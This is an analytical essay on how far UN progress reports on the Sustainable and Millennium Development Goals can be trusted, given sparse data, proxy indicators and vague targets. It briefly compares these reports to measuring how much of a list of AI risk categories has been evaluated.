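# Can progress reports built on many poorly measured indicators be trusted? Development goals and AI risk evaluations

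## What a many-indicator progress report is and what would make it trustworthy

In a many-indicator progress report, an organisation attaches statistics to each of a long list of commitments and sums up the results in one or two headline figures, the numbers people quote for the whole report. A prominent example covers the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 aims that the member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. In *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, published in July 2026, the UN assessed 139 of the targets, or specific commitments, under those goals. It found 36 per cent of them on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent moving too slowly and 15 per cent in a worse state than in 2015.

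The framework has 169 targets, though, and 139 is only the number that the UN felt able to judge. For the other 30, according to the United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026), there are too few data points and no expert analysis to stand in for them. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Verdict | Targets | Share of the 139 judged | Share of all 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
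| On track or already met | 21 | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate progress | 29 | 21% | 17% |
| Marginal progress or stagnation | 68 | 49% | 40% |
| Regression | 21 | 15% | 12% |
| Insufficient data | 30 | – | 18% |

The first two rows make up the 36 per cent. A target is on track if it would be met by the deadline at the past rate of change. The UN's full label for "moderate progress" is "moderate progress, but acceleration needed", which means that these targets will also be missed at the present pace. So the 36 per cent can mislead readers into thinking that a third of the goals are going roughly to plan, even though nobody has told them anything false.

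### From a goal down to a number

The framework has four levels. A goal is a broad aim. Each goal has several targets, each target has one or more indicators (the statistics experts chose to track it), and each indicator has one or more data series (the numbers over time).

For example, Goal 3, good health and well-being, has 13 targets. Target 3.1 is to reduce the world's maternal mortality ratio to 70 by 2030. Indicator 3.1.1 is this ratio, the number of women who die of pregnancy-related causes per 100,000 live births. In the United Nations report, the ratio is 328 for 2000, 228 for 2015 and 197 for 2023. Maternal mortality has fallen substantially since 2000, but if the ratio kept falling at its average rate since 2015, it would still be about 173 in 2030, far above the target.

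Most targets are less tidy. The Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) is the body of statisticians who look after the indicators. Its review of its own experience, *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), cites an estimate that only about 30 per cent of the targets contain an explicit number to reach. An indicator can also have more than one data series. Access to electricity has separate series for towns, the countryside and the whole population, and the UN judges the trend only on the last. The vaccination target has one indicator with four series, one for each vaccine, and the UN uses them all.

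### The two frameworks and who fills them in

The SDGs had a smaller predecessor, the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran to 2015. After the Millennium Declaration of 2000, the UN built a reporting system out of goals, targets and indicators and assessed progress from aggregate figures (United Nations, 2006). The January 2008 version of the United Nations' *Official list of MDGs* (2015) has 8 goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators. The SDGs have 17 goals, 169 targets and, by the count in the United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals and targets*, 234 indicators.

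Some sources give a total of 251 indicators, which counts every line of the list, although thirteen indicators appear on two or three lines each. The series on deaths from disasters, for instance, is used to judge three targets, on poverty, cities and climate, so the 139 verdicts are not all independent of one another.

No single office measures all this. National statistical offices run censuses and surveys and gather administrative records. Each SDG indicator has a custodian agency, an international body whose duties, according to IAEG-SDGs, are to develop the indicator's method, collect the national figures, make them comparable, check estimates with the countries concerned and produce the regional and world totals. The UN Statistics Division keeps the central database and coordinates the annual report. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs prepares that report with more than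 50 international and regional agencies, using data from over 200 countries and territories, according to the UN's launch page. The Secretary-General also presents a separate progress report to the General Assembly. The introduction to the 2026 edition, United Nations (2026), gives the same 36 per cent of 139 targets.

Under the MDGs, international agencies led the group that chose and managed the indicators. For the SDGs, the UN Statistical Commission made national statistical offices the group's members and the agencies observers. This increased national ownership but, by the group's own account, also caused much early friction over who was supposed to do what.

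### The steps by which a report is made

It takes seven steps to get from a political commitment to a headline. Someone makes a choice at each step, and the final figure doesn't show most of those choices.

1. Write the targets. Governments negotiated the SDG targets between 2012 and 2015. Statisticians sent the negotiators 29 technical notes, but had no formal say.
2. Choose the indicators. This came second, and the statisticians had to take the targets as they found them. The General Assembly adopted the list in July 2017, and the Statistical Commission has amended it regularly since, with 36 major changes in 2020 alone.
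3. Collect the data, country by country.
4. Deal with the gaps. An agency can estimate what a country did not report, or leave the space empty.
5. Judge each trend. The UN compares the pace of change since 2015 with the pace that the target requires.
6. Combine the verdicts. The UN averages series into indicators and indicators into targets, then counts the targets in each class.
7. Publish. Somebody decides which figures go in the foreword and which classes to add together there.

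The last step has a large effect, though it looks trivial. The UN prints both "15 per cent are on track" and "36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress" in the same report, based on the same assessment. The Secretary-General's foreword uses the second.

### Three kinds of sparseness

The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) claims that the global database now covers nearly every indicator. That is correct by the UN's figures, which show that the database held 115 indicators in 2016 and holds 233 today. Yet 30 targets have no verdict. Both can be true because people use "missing data" for three different conditions.

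In the worst cases, a target has no usable indicator. When the SDG framework began, nearly 40 per cent of its indicators had no internationally agreed method, so nobody could have filled them in, however much money they had. Every indicator now has a method, but it can still fail to measure what its target is meant to achieve. The UN judges Target 8.9, on sustainable tourism, by tourism's share of GDP and the number of people who work in tourism. The assessment doesn't measure whether that tourism is sustainable, since both figures would rise if the industry grew and polluted more.

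Other indicators are sound but lack data. One global data point cannot show a trend, so a database can "cover" an indicator that contributes nothing to the headline. Targets 4.7, 12.8 and 13.3 share one indicator, on education for sustainable development, and the United Nations' technical note lists no series for any of them. The UN states in its key messages that none of the gender equality targets are on track, but the technical note lists series for only five of the nine, and none for violence against women, unpaid care work, reproductive health access or equal economic rights.

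Other data exist but are old, modelled or drawn from few countries. The maternal mortality figure in the 2026 report is for 2023. The UN tracks how much public spending on health, education and cash transfers reaches the poorest fifth of the population. It has comparable figures for at least one of these sectors in 132 countries, but for all three in only 54. The United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026) explains that agencies often adjust national data and estimate missing data, and that they generally weight countries by population to get a regional figure. But 31 countries held no census between 2015 and 2024, so even their weights must rest on an old count or a projection.

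Only missing data shows up clearly in the headline figure, as the gap between the 139 targets judged and the 169 in total. Target 8.9 has data series with a trend, so it can get a verdict like any other. Thin or modelled data usually don't prevent a verdict either. The UN withholds one when country coverage is too limited or unrepresentative, but otherwise a target with weak data counts exactly as much as one with good data. The 30 unjudged targets are therefore a minimum estimate of the problem.

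### Three tests for a headline

Nobody knows the true value of a figure like the 36 per cent, so nobody can check its accuracy directly. Readers can, however, check how easily the figure shifts. A headline figure deserves trust to the extent that it stays stable under three changes.

A report's conclusion should hold for any plausible values of the missing data. The share of all targets that are on track or making moderate progress is 30 per cent if none of the 30 unjudged targets is, and 47 per cent if all of them are. The statement that fewer than half of the targets are doing even moderately well therefore holds even on the most generous assumption. The exact figure of 36 per cent does not, and nor does the 15 per cent in regression, which could be anything from 12 to 30 per cent of the full list. These ranges are wide because they allow for every possibility, and an analyst who knows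 something about the missing targets can narrow them. But the analyst can't safely assume that the missing targets resemble the others, because the data may be missing not at random, that is, absent for reasons connected with the values they would have shown. For example, a war that stops a household survey will usually also make the households poorer.

A trustworthy report's findings should also hold under another reasonable method. Maternal mortality shows how a small change in method can alter a verdict. The UN judges target 3.1 on the mortality ratio alone, which gives "marginal progress" under its formulas. Its annual report also gives the share of births attended by a skilled health professional, which rose from 80 to 87 per cent between 2015 and 2025 and is on track for a target of 90 per cent. If the UN averaged the two using the same formulas, target 3.1 would move up to "moderate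 progress" and the headline would rise by one percentage point, to 37 per cent. Either choice is defensible, since one series measures deaths and the other measures a service meant to prevent them. The effect on the headline is small, but many of the 139 targets involve a similar choice. Other organisations have made different choices throughout, and IAEG-SDGs note that the UN, the EU's statistical office Eurostat and the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network, may reach different assessments because no common method exists.

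It should also hold when the data change. Agencies revise old figures as new surveys come in, and sometimes they change what is being measured. The MDG target on extreme poverty referred to a dollar a day, its indicator used $1.25, and the current SDG figure uses $3.00 at 2021 purchasing power. The 2026 report warns that its series may not be comparable with earlier ones, and figures can differ even within one edition. The introduction gives the number of people suffering from food insecurity as 2.3 billion, while the chapter on hunger gives 2.1 billion. The chapter has new estimates for 2025, and the introduction may have kept an older number. The UN had already issued a revised version of the report by August, a month after the launch. To apply this test, an evaluator would take a headline from some years ago, recompute it for the same years from today's data, and check whether the result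 still supports it.

### The same question about AI

Artificial intelligence has begun to raise the same problem. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or causes, and publish some of the results (first-party evaluation). Government institutes, academics and private testers run and publish others (third-party evaluation). Together, these evaluations cover only some categories of risk. Anyone deciding whether to buy, license or regulate a model would like a single measure of how much has been checked. The obvious candidate is evaluation coverage, the share of listed risk categories on which somebody has reported results for that model. This figure has the same form as the SDG headline, and a reader can apply the same three tests to it, but it lacks an agreed denominator. Governments agreed on 169 SDG targets, so a reader who objects to the UN's denominator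 of 139 can use 169 instead. No body with comparable authority has settled a list of AI risks, so whoever writes the report can raise coverage by choosing a shorter list or lower it by choosing a longer one.

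## Writing targets and choosing indicators that can be measured

Negotiators can agree on targets that nobody can measure. The wording of a target can make measurement fail before anyone collects data, because it may set no number to reach or combine several aims. In other cases, the only available statistic may be a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

SDG target 12.5, for example, is to "substantially reduce waste generation" by 2030. It doesn't define "substantially", so two honest analysts with the same data could disagree about whether a 5 per cent cut meets the target.

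The MDG target on water and sanitation did have a number, but it combined two aims. Governments promised to halve the proportion of people without "safe drinking water and basic sanitation". According to *Hygiene, Sanitation, and Water*, the world was on track in 2010 to meet the water aim but would miss the sanitation aim by a billion people. A strict reader would say the target was failing, while one who averaged the two aims might say it was doing moderately well.

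Target 17.4 calls for debt relief and restructuring, but its only indicator is the cost of servicing debt relative to exports. Social Watch's *SDG indicators* points out that this ratio measures the burden of debt but not what anyone has done to reduce it. The ratio would also improve if the price of a country's copper exports rose. Proxies can also make performance look better than it is. SDG Watch Europe, a coalition of campaign groups, objects to Eurostat's measure of European consumption because it leaves out much of the raw material used to make imported goods. With that material included, the figure for Europe's imports is around 2.5 times higher.

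### Targets first, indicators afterwards

The 2026 review by IAEG-SDGs explains how so many SDG targets ended up hard to measure. A task team of 26 people wrote it, many of whom had helped to build the framework. The team's chairs were Cara Williams, who co-chaired IAEG-SDGs until June 2025, and Mariana Neves of the UN Development Programme. Other members came from custodian agencies. It is unsurprising that they judge the framework "on balance, a major achievement", but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults, so their criticisms deserve some weight. Their diagnosis calls for a little more suspicion, because it comes largely from statisticians and amounts to saying that politicians should have listened to them.

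By their account, governments worked in two stages. A working group of member states drafted the goals and targets by 2014, and a second round of negotiations turned the draft into the final agenda in 2015. Negotiators in the second round could refine the targets, on the understanding that they would not change the substance. After governments adopted the agenda that September, the targets could no longer be refined. Their resolution required everyone to preserve the targets' "political balance, integration and ambition".

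This was presumably justified, since the text was a bargain among 193 countries. If one of them had reopened a target because it was hard to measure, others could have reopened targets they disliked for other reasons. The statisticians themselves said they shouldn't define or alter political goals, and asked only that targets have numbers and dates "to the extent possible".

In February 2015, while the UN's targets were still in draft, the International Council for Science and the International Social Science Council published *Review of targets for the sustainable development goals* (2015), the work of more than 40 researchers. The researchers found 29 per cent of the targets well defined, 54 per cent in need of more work, and 17 per cent weak or non-essential. According to the International Science Council's summary, the inequality targets were mostly activities rather than endpoints. A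 government can complete an activity without reducing inequality.

The final text was not much more exact. Gennari and D'Orazio, two statisticians at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, estimate in a 2020 article that IAEG-SDGs cite that about 30 per cent of the adopted targets state a quantitative level of achievement. This figure is close to the earlier 29 per cent only by coincidence, because the scientists were judging clarity and evidence, not counting targets that contained numbers. Dates were easier to agree on. In *A note on assessing progress towards the SDG targets*, D'Orazio and Gennari count 21 targets due in 2020, 3 in 2025 and 145 in 2030, which accounts for all 169.

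The negotiators decided what would count as enough progress for only about 30 per cent of the 169 targets, or about 51, yet the UN publishes verdicts on 139. Somebody else must therefore have decided for at least 88 of those. Some organisations borrow a number from the best-performing countries, while others check only whether the statistic moved in the right direction. D'Orazio and Gennari object to borrowed numbers because they think setting targets is policymakers' job and statisticians should only measure progress towards them.

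IAEG-SDGs had only nine months to produce a complete indicator framework. Statisticians had already drawn up a provisional list of 304 indicators, mostly from proposals by international agencies, and statistical offices in 70 countries had quickly assessed them. Three public consultations then brought in more than 12,000 comments. The group had hoped to have one indicator per target but gave up on this because so many targets had several parts.

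Politics also continued within this formally technical process. Some members had instructions from their governments to oppose sensitive indicators, and custodian agencies sometimes lobbied national ministries for indicators whose methods worried the group.

Three of the review's eight recommendations concern design: writing targets with clear numbers and involving statisticians from the start, settling who decides what, and checking an indicator's concept, method and cost before adopting it. The other five concern running the system afterwards: filling the most important gaps instead of all of them, funding statistical offices and giving them clear mandates, letting countries check the figures that agencies publish about them, using the data in national planning, and being open about methods and limitations.

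Most of this is sensible, but the advice about clear targets is old. UN statisticians said the same in 2013, after reviewing the MDGs, and governments adopted the SDG targets anyway, so repeating it is unlikely to achieve much on its own. The new suggestion is to give statisticians a formal advisory role during the negotiations, where previously they had responded to short-notice requests.

### Attaran's case against the MDG health targets

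The MDGs had fewer targets and more of them had numbers, but a numerical target is not much use if nobody can measure what it refers to. Attaran (2005) argued in *An Immeasurable Crisis?*, published in PLoS Medicine, that five years into the project this was true of several of the most important health targets.

Governments had promised to halt and begin to reverse the incidence of malaria by 2015. Attaran objected that nobody had reliable figures for the start of the period, so there was no baseline from which to judge a reversal, and that neither household surveys nor most countries' health records could measure incidence with any accuracy. Scientists at the World Health Organization (WHO) had written that measuring the overall rate would not generally be possible, and two months later the UN chose that rate as the main malaria measure. In 2005 the WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency,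 still thought it "too soon" to know whether malaria had risen or fallen since 2000.

For maternal mortality, the target was a cut of three quarters from the 1990 level. The latest estimate, for 2000, was 400 deaths per 100,000 births, but the plausible range ran from about 210 to 620, and even that range was an educated guess rather than a statistical confidence interval. The agencies' own scientists warned against comparing the figures for 1990 and 2000. The UN has since revised its estimate for 2000 to 328, nearly a fifth lower, which supports their caution. The SDG target is better written in one respect, because an analyst needs only one good measurement to know whether the ratio has fallen to 70, whereas checking for a cut of three quarters requires two, one of them for 1990.

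Attaran found that the WHO's method for calculating the share of tuberculosis cases that health services detect was circular. The WHO divided the number of reported cases by an estimate of all new cases, but it derived that estimate from an estimate of the share detected. Suppose a country reports 60,000 cases, and experts guess that this is 60 per cent of the total. The estimated total is then 100,000, and the calculated detection rate is 60 per cent, the same as the original guess.

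Child mortality was his exception. Parents remember the birth or death of a child, so they can answer survey questions about it accurately. Interviews with about 7,000 women per country every five years can reliably detect a change of 15 per cent. Surveys had found that child mortality fell by 30 per cent in Ghana between 1988 and 1998 and rose by 44 per cent in Zimbabwe over roughly the same period. But even a well-measured average can hide the gap between rich and poor. Reidpath, Morel and colleagues (2009), in *The Millennium Development Goals Fail Poor Children*, noted that the rate among a country's richest families is often a half or a quarter of that among its poorest.

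Attaran wanted outside scientists to review every target and indicator. He argued that the UN should amend any that nobody could measure, and abandon them only if amendment proved impossible. But the UN's Deputy Secretary-General had already told the organisation's statisticians in a memo that formal proposals for new indicators would have to wait until after the 2005 summit, which "should not be distracted by arguments over the measurement of the MDGs". The memo later stopped being publicly available, and the journal posted a copy (Attaran, 2006, *Correction*).

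One anonymous reviewer of Attaran's article thought he had missed the point, since the goals were a shared vision and not a measuring exercise. Attaran answered that no European or American government could set an unemployment target and then say that it was a shared vision and not a matter of measuring the unemployment rate.

McArthur, Sachs and Schmidt-Traub (2005) replied more substantially in *Response to Amir Attaran*, on behalf of the UN Millennium Project, which worked on plans for achieving the goals. They conceded that the data on malaria and tuberculosis were weak, and blamed rich countries for spending too little. They pointed out that world leaders choose the goals and the UN can only look for suitable indicators. They also thought that Attaran had generalised from the hardest cases, and that the world could measure malnutrition, school enrolment and access to basic infrastructure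 quite well.

Most importantly, they rejected the idea that imperfect measurement rules out having a goal. Emergency obstetric care saves women's lives whether or not a country can count maternal deaths precisely, and governments can monitor whether they are providing it. A goal also attracts money and attention to the missing statistics. This is a good argument, though it slightly overstates the position of Attaran, who preferred amending the targets to dropping them.

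In *Author's Reply* (2005), Attaran tested the claim that he had picked atypical examples. He used the UN's published analysis of data availability for all its MDG indicators, 48 by the official count. For each indicator, he looked up the share of countries with one measurement from around 1990 and another from after 1999, because a trend can't be measured without both. Two indicators had both measurements in 98 per cent of countries, 26 had both in no country, and the median indicator had both in 5 per cent.

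He also doubted the excuse that measurement costs too much. Sites in Tanzania that tracked births and deaths in sample districts cost about one cent per person per year, so covering the world's four billion poorest people would cost perhaps $40 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of foreign aid.

His figures show that measurement was also poor outside health, but not that a goal without data is useless. They also show only whether two numbers exist, and a target can have plenty of numbers and still mislead. The best-known example falls under "access to basic infrastructure", one of the areas in which McArthur and colleagues thought measurement was good.

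### The drinking-water target

Under the MDGs, governments agreed to halve the proportion of people without "sustainable access to safe drinking water" between 1990 and 2015. A joint WHO and UNICEF programme monitored this by counting the people who used an "improved source". *Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water* lists piped water, public taps, boreholes, rainwater, and protected wells and springs as improved, and unprotected wells, unprotected springs and rivers as not improved.

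An interviewer can ask a family where its water comes from, but finding out whether the water is clean takes a test. So although the target was for safe water, the indicator recorded the type of water supply. In 2012 the two agencies reported that the world had met the target in 2010, five years early. According to a later meta-analysis, *Association of Supply Type with Fecal Contamination of Source Water*, they also said that the number of people with safe water was probably an overestimate.

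Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012), in *Global Access to Safe Water*, tried to work out how large the overestimate was. They began with the only nationally representative water tests then available, which came from a WHO and UNICEF project. They then used statistical models based on national indicators of environment and development to predict, for most countries, how much of the piped and other improved supply had faecal contamination and how much lacked basic protection against it.

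They estimated that 1.8 billion people, or 28 per cent of the world, used unsafe water. The official count for 2010 was about 780 million people without an improved source. The difference suggests that roughly a billion people whom the UN counted as served were drinking contaminated water. If supplies without proper sanitary protection also count as unsafe, the total could be as high as 3 billion, or 47 per cent of the world.

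By this stricter standard, the world would have met the target by 2010 only if at least 56 per cent of people had unsafe water in 1990. Halving that share would have been a very large improvement in twenty years, and nobody had the water tests from 1990 to confirm it. The 1.8 billion figure is modelled from a small set of tests extended to most of the world, so the exact number deserves less confidence than the finding that the official count was far too low.

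The label "improved" did have some meaning, however. *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the available studies and found that improved sources give some sanitary protection but don't guarantee clean water. The indicator was a reasonable guide to whether water supplies were getting better, but it could not show that governments had met a target for safe water. The headline "the share of people without an improved source has halved" would have been less exciting but true. Readers make the same mistake when they treat a high score on an AI benchmark as a measure of what a model can do outside the test.

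The SDG indicator is stricter. It measures the share of people using "safely managed" drinking water, which must come from an improved source and be free of faecal contamination and of priority chemicals such as arsenic and fluoride, as *Microbiological contamination of improved water sources, Mozambique* explains. The programme also once classed bottled water as unimproved, but it now accepts packaged and delivered water as improved. Anyone comparing the old and new figures therefore has to account for this reclassification as well as the contamination requirements.

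On this stricter view, the problem is still very large. *Fecal Contamination in Point of Use (POU) Drinking Water* cites a WHO estimate that at least 1.7 billion people relied on a contaminated water source in 2022. The similar estimate of 1.8 billion for 2010 doesn't show that almost nothing changed, because the methods differ and the world's population has grown.

Testing also requires choosing where to sample the water and which bacteria to look for. Many families carry water home from a distant tap and store it, so water that was clean at the source can be contaminated by the time they drink it. The same review found contamination in about 65 per cent of drinking water at the point of use in Ethiopia. The figure was 53 per cent in studies that looked for *E. coli* and 73 per cent in those that looked for faecal coliforms, a broader group of bacteria. The new indicator matches the target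 much more closely, but it costs more to measure, and a country that has never tested its water could report on the old indicator but not on this one.

### A long list or a short one

People who have to produce the statistics tend to favour a short list of targets. MacFeely, an OECD statistician who also contributed to the 2026 review, describes the MDG process as fairly light, with subject experts producing a limited set of focused targets that already had indicators attached. IAEG-SDGs think that 169 targets diluted attention and stretched statistical offices, many of which have flat or falling budgets. In 2016 the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a data-funding network, estimated that producing the SDG indicators that already had methods would cost $2.8 to $3 billion a year for 144 low- and middle-income countries. Most of the extra money that governments and agencies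 had expected never arrived.

But the MDG list was short, and its median indicator still had a usable pair of measurements in only 5 per cent of countries. A shorter list helps only if the people shortening it keep what they can measure. But a list of only measurable targets would make it policy to favour those that are easier to achieve and monitor. A 2014 review, *The Millennium Development Goals*, found signs that attention had drifted towards such targets over time, and that the framework neglected key environmental issues.

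The opposing argument is that a hard target forces people to develop the statistics it needs, as McArthur and colleagues predicted. Attaran objected that the UN had adopted its maternal mortality goal in 1990, and fifteen years later the Millennium Project itself was calling the data unreliable. The SDGs have a better record on methods. In 2017, 83 of the 230 indicators had no agreed method. By December 2019, according to the UN Statistical Commission's *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025), only 20 still lacked one, and since 2020 every indicator on the list has had one. The number without a method fell to zero partly because a 2020 review removed or replaced some indicators instead of finding methods for them. But the work did produce new standards for measuring violence against children and deaths in conflict. The indicator on conflict deaths was included partly because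 civil society groups pressed for it. Some of these methods would no doubt have been developed eventually, but international standards normally take many years, and it is hard to believe that so many would have been finished together without the deadline.

An indicator can have an agreed method and still have no data. In October 2025, a decade into the SDGs, the global SDG database had no data for two of the 234 indicators, according to the UN Statistical Commission. One of them was 5.2.2, on sexual violence against women by people other than their partners. Its inclusion on the list had kept attention on the subject, and the Commission expected some figures by that December. The SDGs gave statistical offices political cover to measure corruption and bribery, according to IAEG-SDGs, but governments still resist measuring inequality and subsidies.

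So the evidence modestly favours keeping hard-to-measure targets on the list, but it does not support scoring them with whatever number is available. IAEG-SDGs propose a compromise in which every country reports a small core of indicators, with more detailed lists for particular subjects. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement on nature, already separates "headline" from "component" indicators in this way. The group acknowledges that governments could use a selective list to avoid subjects on which they do badly. A report can guard against this by counting unmeasured targets in the total and marking them as unmeasured.

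## Counting the data and asking who produced them

Data exist for nearly all of the SDG framework or for about a fifth of it, depending on what one counts. By the UN's count, which is the most favorable, the global database covers nearly every indicator, up from roughly half in 2016. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) reports that the database grew from about 330,000 data points to over 3 million in the same period.

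The number is lower when we count targets or look at particular countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that its average member can measure its distance from only 114 of the 169 targets. Two World Bank economists, Dang and Serajuddin (2019), applied a stricter test in *Tracking the Sustainable Development Goals*. They looked for a figure for every country, indicator and year from 2012 to 2016, and found that the database held 19 per cent of them.

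| What is counted | Number | Out of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators with any data in the global database, September 2024 | 229 | 231 | 99% |
| Targets the UN can judge for the world as a whole, 2026 | 139 | 169 | 82% |
| Indicators in Tier I, March 2026 | 165 | 234 | 71% |
| Targets measurable in the average OECD country | 114 | 169 | 67% |
| Single figures, 2012 to 2016 | – | one per country, indicator and year | 19% |

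Some of these rates seem inconsistent because they have different requirements. The UN can judge 82 per cent of targets, although only 71 per cent of indicators are in Tier I, its class for good data coverage, because one usable series can be enough to judge a target. The OECD puts its members' coverage of targets at 75 to 85 per cent, well above 114 out of 169 (67 per cent). Presumably the OECD counts a target as covered once it has some indicator, even if nobody can say how far the country still has to go.

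A coverage rate can also rise because indicators without data are removed from the list. In October 2024, 229 of the 231 indicators then on the list had data, according to IAEG-SDGs' *Data availability review/tier classification updates* (2024). The two exceptions were the sexual violence indicator that still lacked data a year later and one on public participation in city planning. In 2023 the agencies responsible for the violence indicator had promised figures for 2024, and in 2024 they promised them for 2025. The group asked for a realistic timetable and warned that it might otherwise consider deleting both indicators, which would have raised coverage to 100 per cent without any new data.

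### What Tier I status means

The tier system sets a stricter test than the database total. Under IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026), an indicator in either tier must have a clear concept and an internationally agreed method. Tier I also requires regular data from at least half of the countries in each region to which the indicator applies, and those countries must have at least half of the region's people. Indicators that fall short of this are in Tier II. In March 2026 there were 165 indicators in Tier I, 61 in Tier II and 8 with components in both. In April 2019, by Dang and Serajuddin's count, only 101 of 232 were in Tier I, so there has been improvement on this measure too.

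But half is a low bar. A region of 20 countries passes if ten of them report regularly and together have half of its people, even if the other ten have no data. If every region were like this, an indicator could be in the top tier with no data for half the countries in the world.

Actual cases come fairly close. In October 2024 IAEG-SDGs recommended Tier I status for the indicator on income growth among the poorest 40 per cent, which had data for 123 of 193 countries. It recommended the same for an indicator of water quality in rivers and lakes, also with data for 123 countries. That indicator did not meet the criteria in every region, but its overall coverage, above 50 per cent of countries and 75 per cent of population, was apparently enough. The group deferred an indicator on investment promotion, which had data for 178 countries, because some of the figures were estimates and the group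 wanted to know how many had come from the countries themselves.

Tier I status is reasonable evidence that a regional or world average is based on actual data. A minister can learn almost nothing from it about her own country, where, as the IAEG-SDGs note, the available data may not match the global tier. Countries can draw up their own tier classification.

### Why one data point is not enough

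An indicator can have a figure for nearly every country and still show no trend, if all the figures are for the same year. Adib, Salama and colleagues (2026), in *Data gaps affecting health-related sustainable development goal indicators*, found four such indicators. Working at the WHO's European office, they checked whether 43 health-related indicators had a figure for each of 194 countries in each year from 2015 to 2024. For deaths caused by unsafe water, poor sanitation and lack of hygiene, their counts imply that 183 countries (94 per cent) had a figure, but all the figures were for a single year.

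They found the same for road deaths, deaths from air pollution, and violence against women by their partners. All four indicators are in Tier I, which requires data to be produced regularly. Judging by the database, data for one year in ten does not seem to meet that requirement.

The UN counts a country as having trend data once it has two data points since 2015. Two is the fewest that can show a change, but they can still mislead. The UN estimates that the world's extreme poverty rate fell from nearly 14 per cent in 2015 to roughly 11 per cent in 2019, jumped in the pandemic, and has since fallen more slowly than before. A country whose poverty rate followed the same path would appear to be making steady progress if its surveys were in 2015 and 2019, but in crisis if they were in 2019 and 2021. Dang and Serajuddin make a similar point about economic growth. Some countries grew for three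 years and then slipped back, so an analyst who had only the last two years of data would think a country was declining when it had grown overall.

Many countries lack even two comparable data points on poverty. From 2002 to 2011, 57 of the 155 countries where the World Bank monitors poverty had at most one poverty figure. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 27 of 48 countries had two or more comparable household surveys between 1990 and 2012.

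### Where the gaps are

Dang and Serajuddin found some data for 134 of the 244 indicators then on the list, or 55 per cent, but no goal had more than 40 per cent of its individual figures, and six had less than 10 per cent. On climate action, 96 countries had no figures for any indicator, compared with only four on life on land.

Their 19 per cent somewhat understates coverage. The denominator includes all 249 countries and territories that the UN recognises for statistical purposes, among them Bouvet Island, which is uninhabited, and Sark, which has about 600 people. But even if every figure in the database belonged to one of the UN's 193 member states, counting only those states would raise the share to just 25 per cent or so. A better objection is that nobody needs every indicator every year. A country that runs a good poverty survey every three years is well informed about poverty, but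 this method counts two thirds of its poverty figures as missing. The database has also grown a lot since 2016, so the estimate is a guide to how much the choice of unit matters and shouldn't be quoted as today's coverage.

Adib and colleagues give a more recent count, for a subject on which data are relatively good. More than 90 per cent of the possible figures were missing for 8 of the 27 targets they examined. Child mortality had the most complete data, with 10 per cent missing, which is what one missing year out of ten would produce. In 2024, 41 of the 43 indicators lacked over 90 per cent of their figures, compared with 11 in 2019. Most of that increase may be due to delay, since figures can take two years to process. But some series have stopped. Data on air quality in cities were nearly complete until 2020, and there have been none since.

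Their percentages also need care. Malaria incidence is a single series in their table, so 194 countries and ten years should give 1,940 possible figures. They counted 7,760 possible figures, found 963, and reported 88 per cent missing. Out of 1,940, about 50 per cent would be missing, and even that overstates the gap, because many countries have no malaria to count. The 963 figures are what 107 countries would supply in nine years, which may be nearly everything a malaria specialist would want. The finding that some indicators have only one year of data is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the denominator.

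The UN and the OECD largely agree on which goals have the worst data. The UN lists gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice. The OECD names the same four and adds life below water and life on land. It says its members can measure fewer than a third of the targets in these areas. Data on health, education and energy are close to complete. Most OECD members can afford good statistics, so poverty can't fully explain the gaps. Some of these subjects are newer to official statistics, and governments would rather not publish data on some of them. Adib and colleagues say that governments sometimes limit reporting on violence against women and children.

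It is harder to say which countries have the worst data. On Adib and colleagues' health indicators, Africa ties with South-East Asia for the fewest severe gaps, though one would expect it to have the most. In each of these two regions, 12 indicators lacked more than 90 per cent of their figures, compared with 13 in Europe, 15 in both the Americas and the Eastern Mediterranean, and 16 in the Western Pacific. This may be partly because international agencies have long paid for health surveys in poor countries and rarely do so in rich ones. If so, Africa's relatively good position depends on money that other governments can withdraw.

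### Surveys that depend on donors

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are the most important example. Their interviewers visit households in low- and middle-income countries and ask about births, deaths, illness and living conditions. The United States has largely funded the programme. *Data gaps towards health development goals, 47 low- and middle-income countries* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared the main household surveys and found that the DHS could measure 22 health-related indicators, more than any other survey. UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys could measure 14, and living standards surveys 11. The three overlap a good deal, but the counts imply that ten of the 22 DHS indicators are in neither of the other two surveys.

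Aid has since fallen. According to the United Nations, official development assistance dropped by 6.1 per cent in 2024 and by a further 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The American cuts of 2025 put the survival of the DHS in doubt. That year the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population, an association of demographers, published a piece under the heading "The end of the DHS programme". In April 2026, Adib and colleagues wrote more cautiously of potential funding cuts or even termination.

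It is easier to say which figures depend on these surveys than which future rounds will take place. Figures on violence by partners and violence against children are among the most exposed, because large household surveys are often the only way to measure them. The database already has few such figures. For violence against children by caregivers, Adib and colleagues' table implies 87 figures for 194 countries over ten years. Drinking water and sanitation also depend heavily on surveys, although the UNICEF programme could replace some of what the DHS provided. Tuberculosis and hepatitis B would lose much less data. Between 2015 and 2020, surveys measured tuberculosis incidence in only two of the 47 countries and hepatitis B in three, so most figures for these diseases must come from elsewhere.

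If the surveys stopped, the UN's main coverage rates would barely change. Old figures stay in the database, so a country that has had two data points since 2015 will still have two in 2030. Because the rates measure accumulated data, they can keep rising while current information gets worse. Producers could show this by publishing the age of each country's latest figure alongside the coverage rate.

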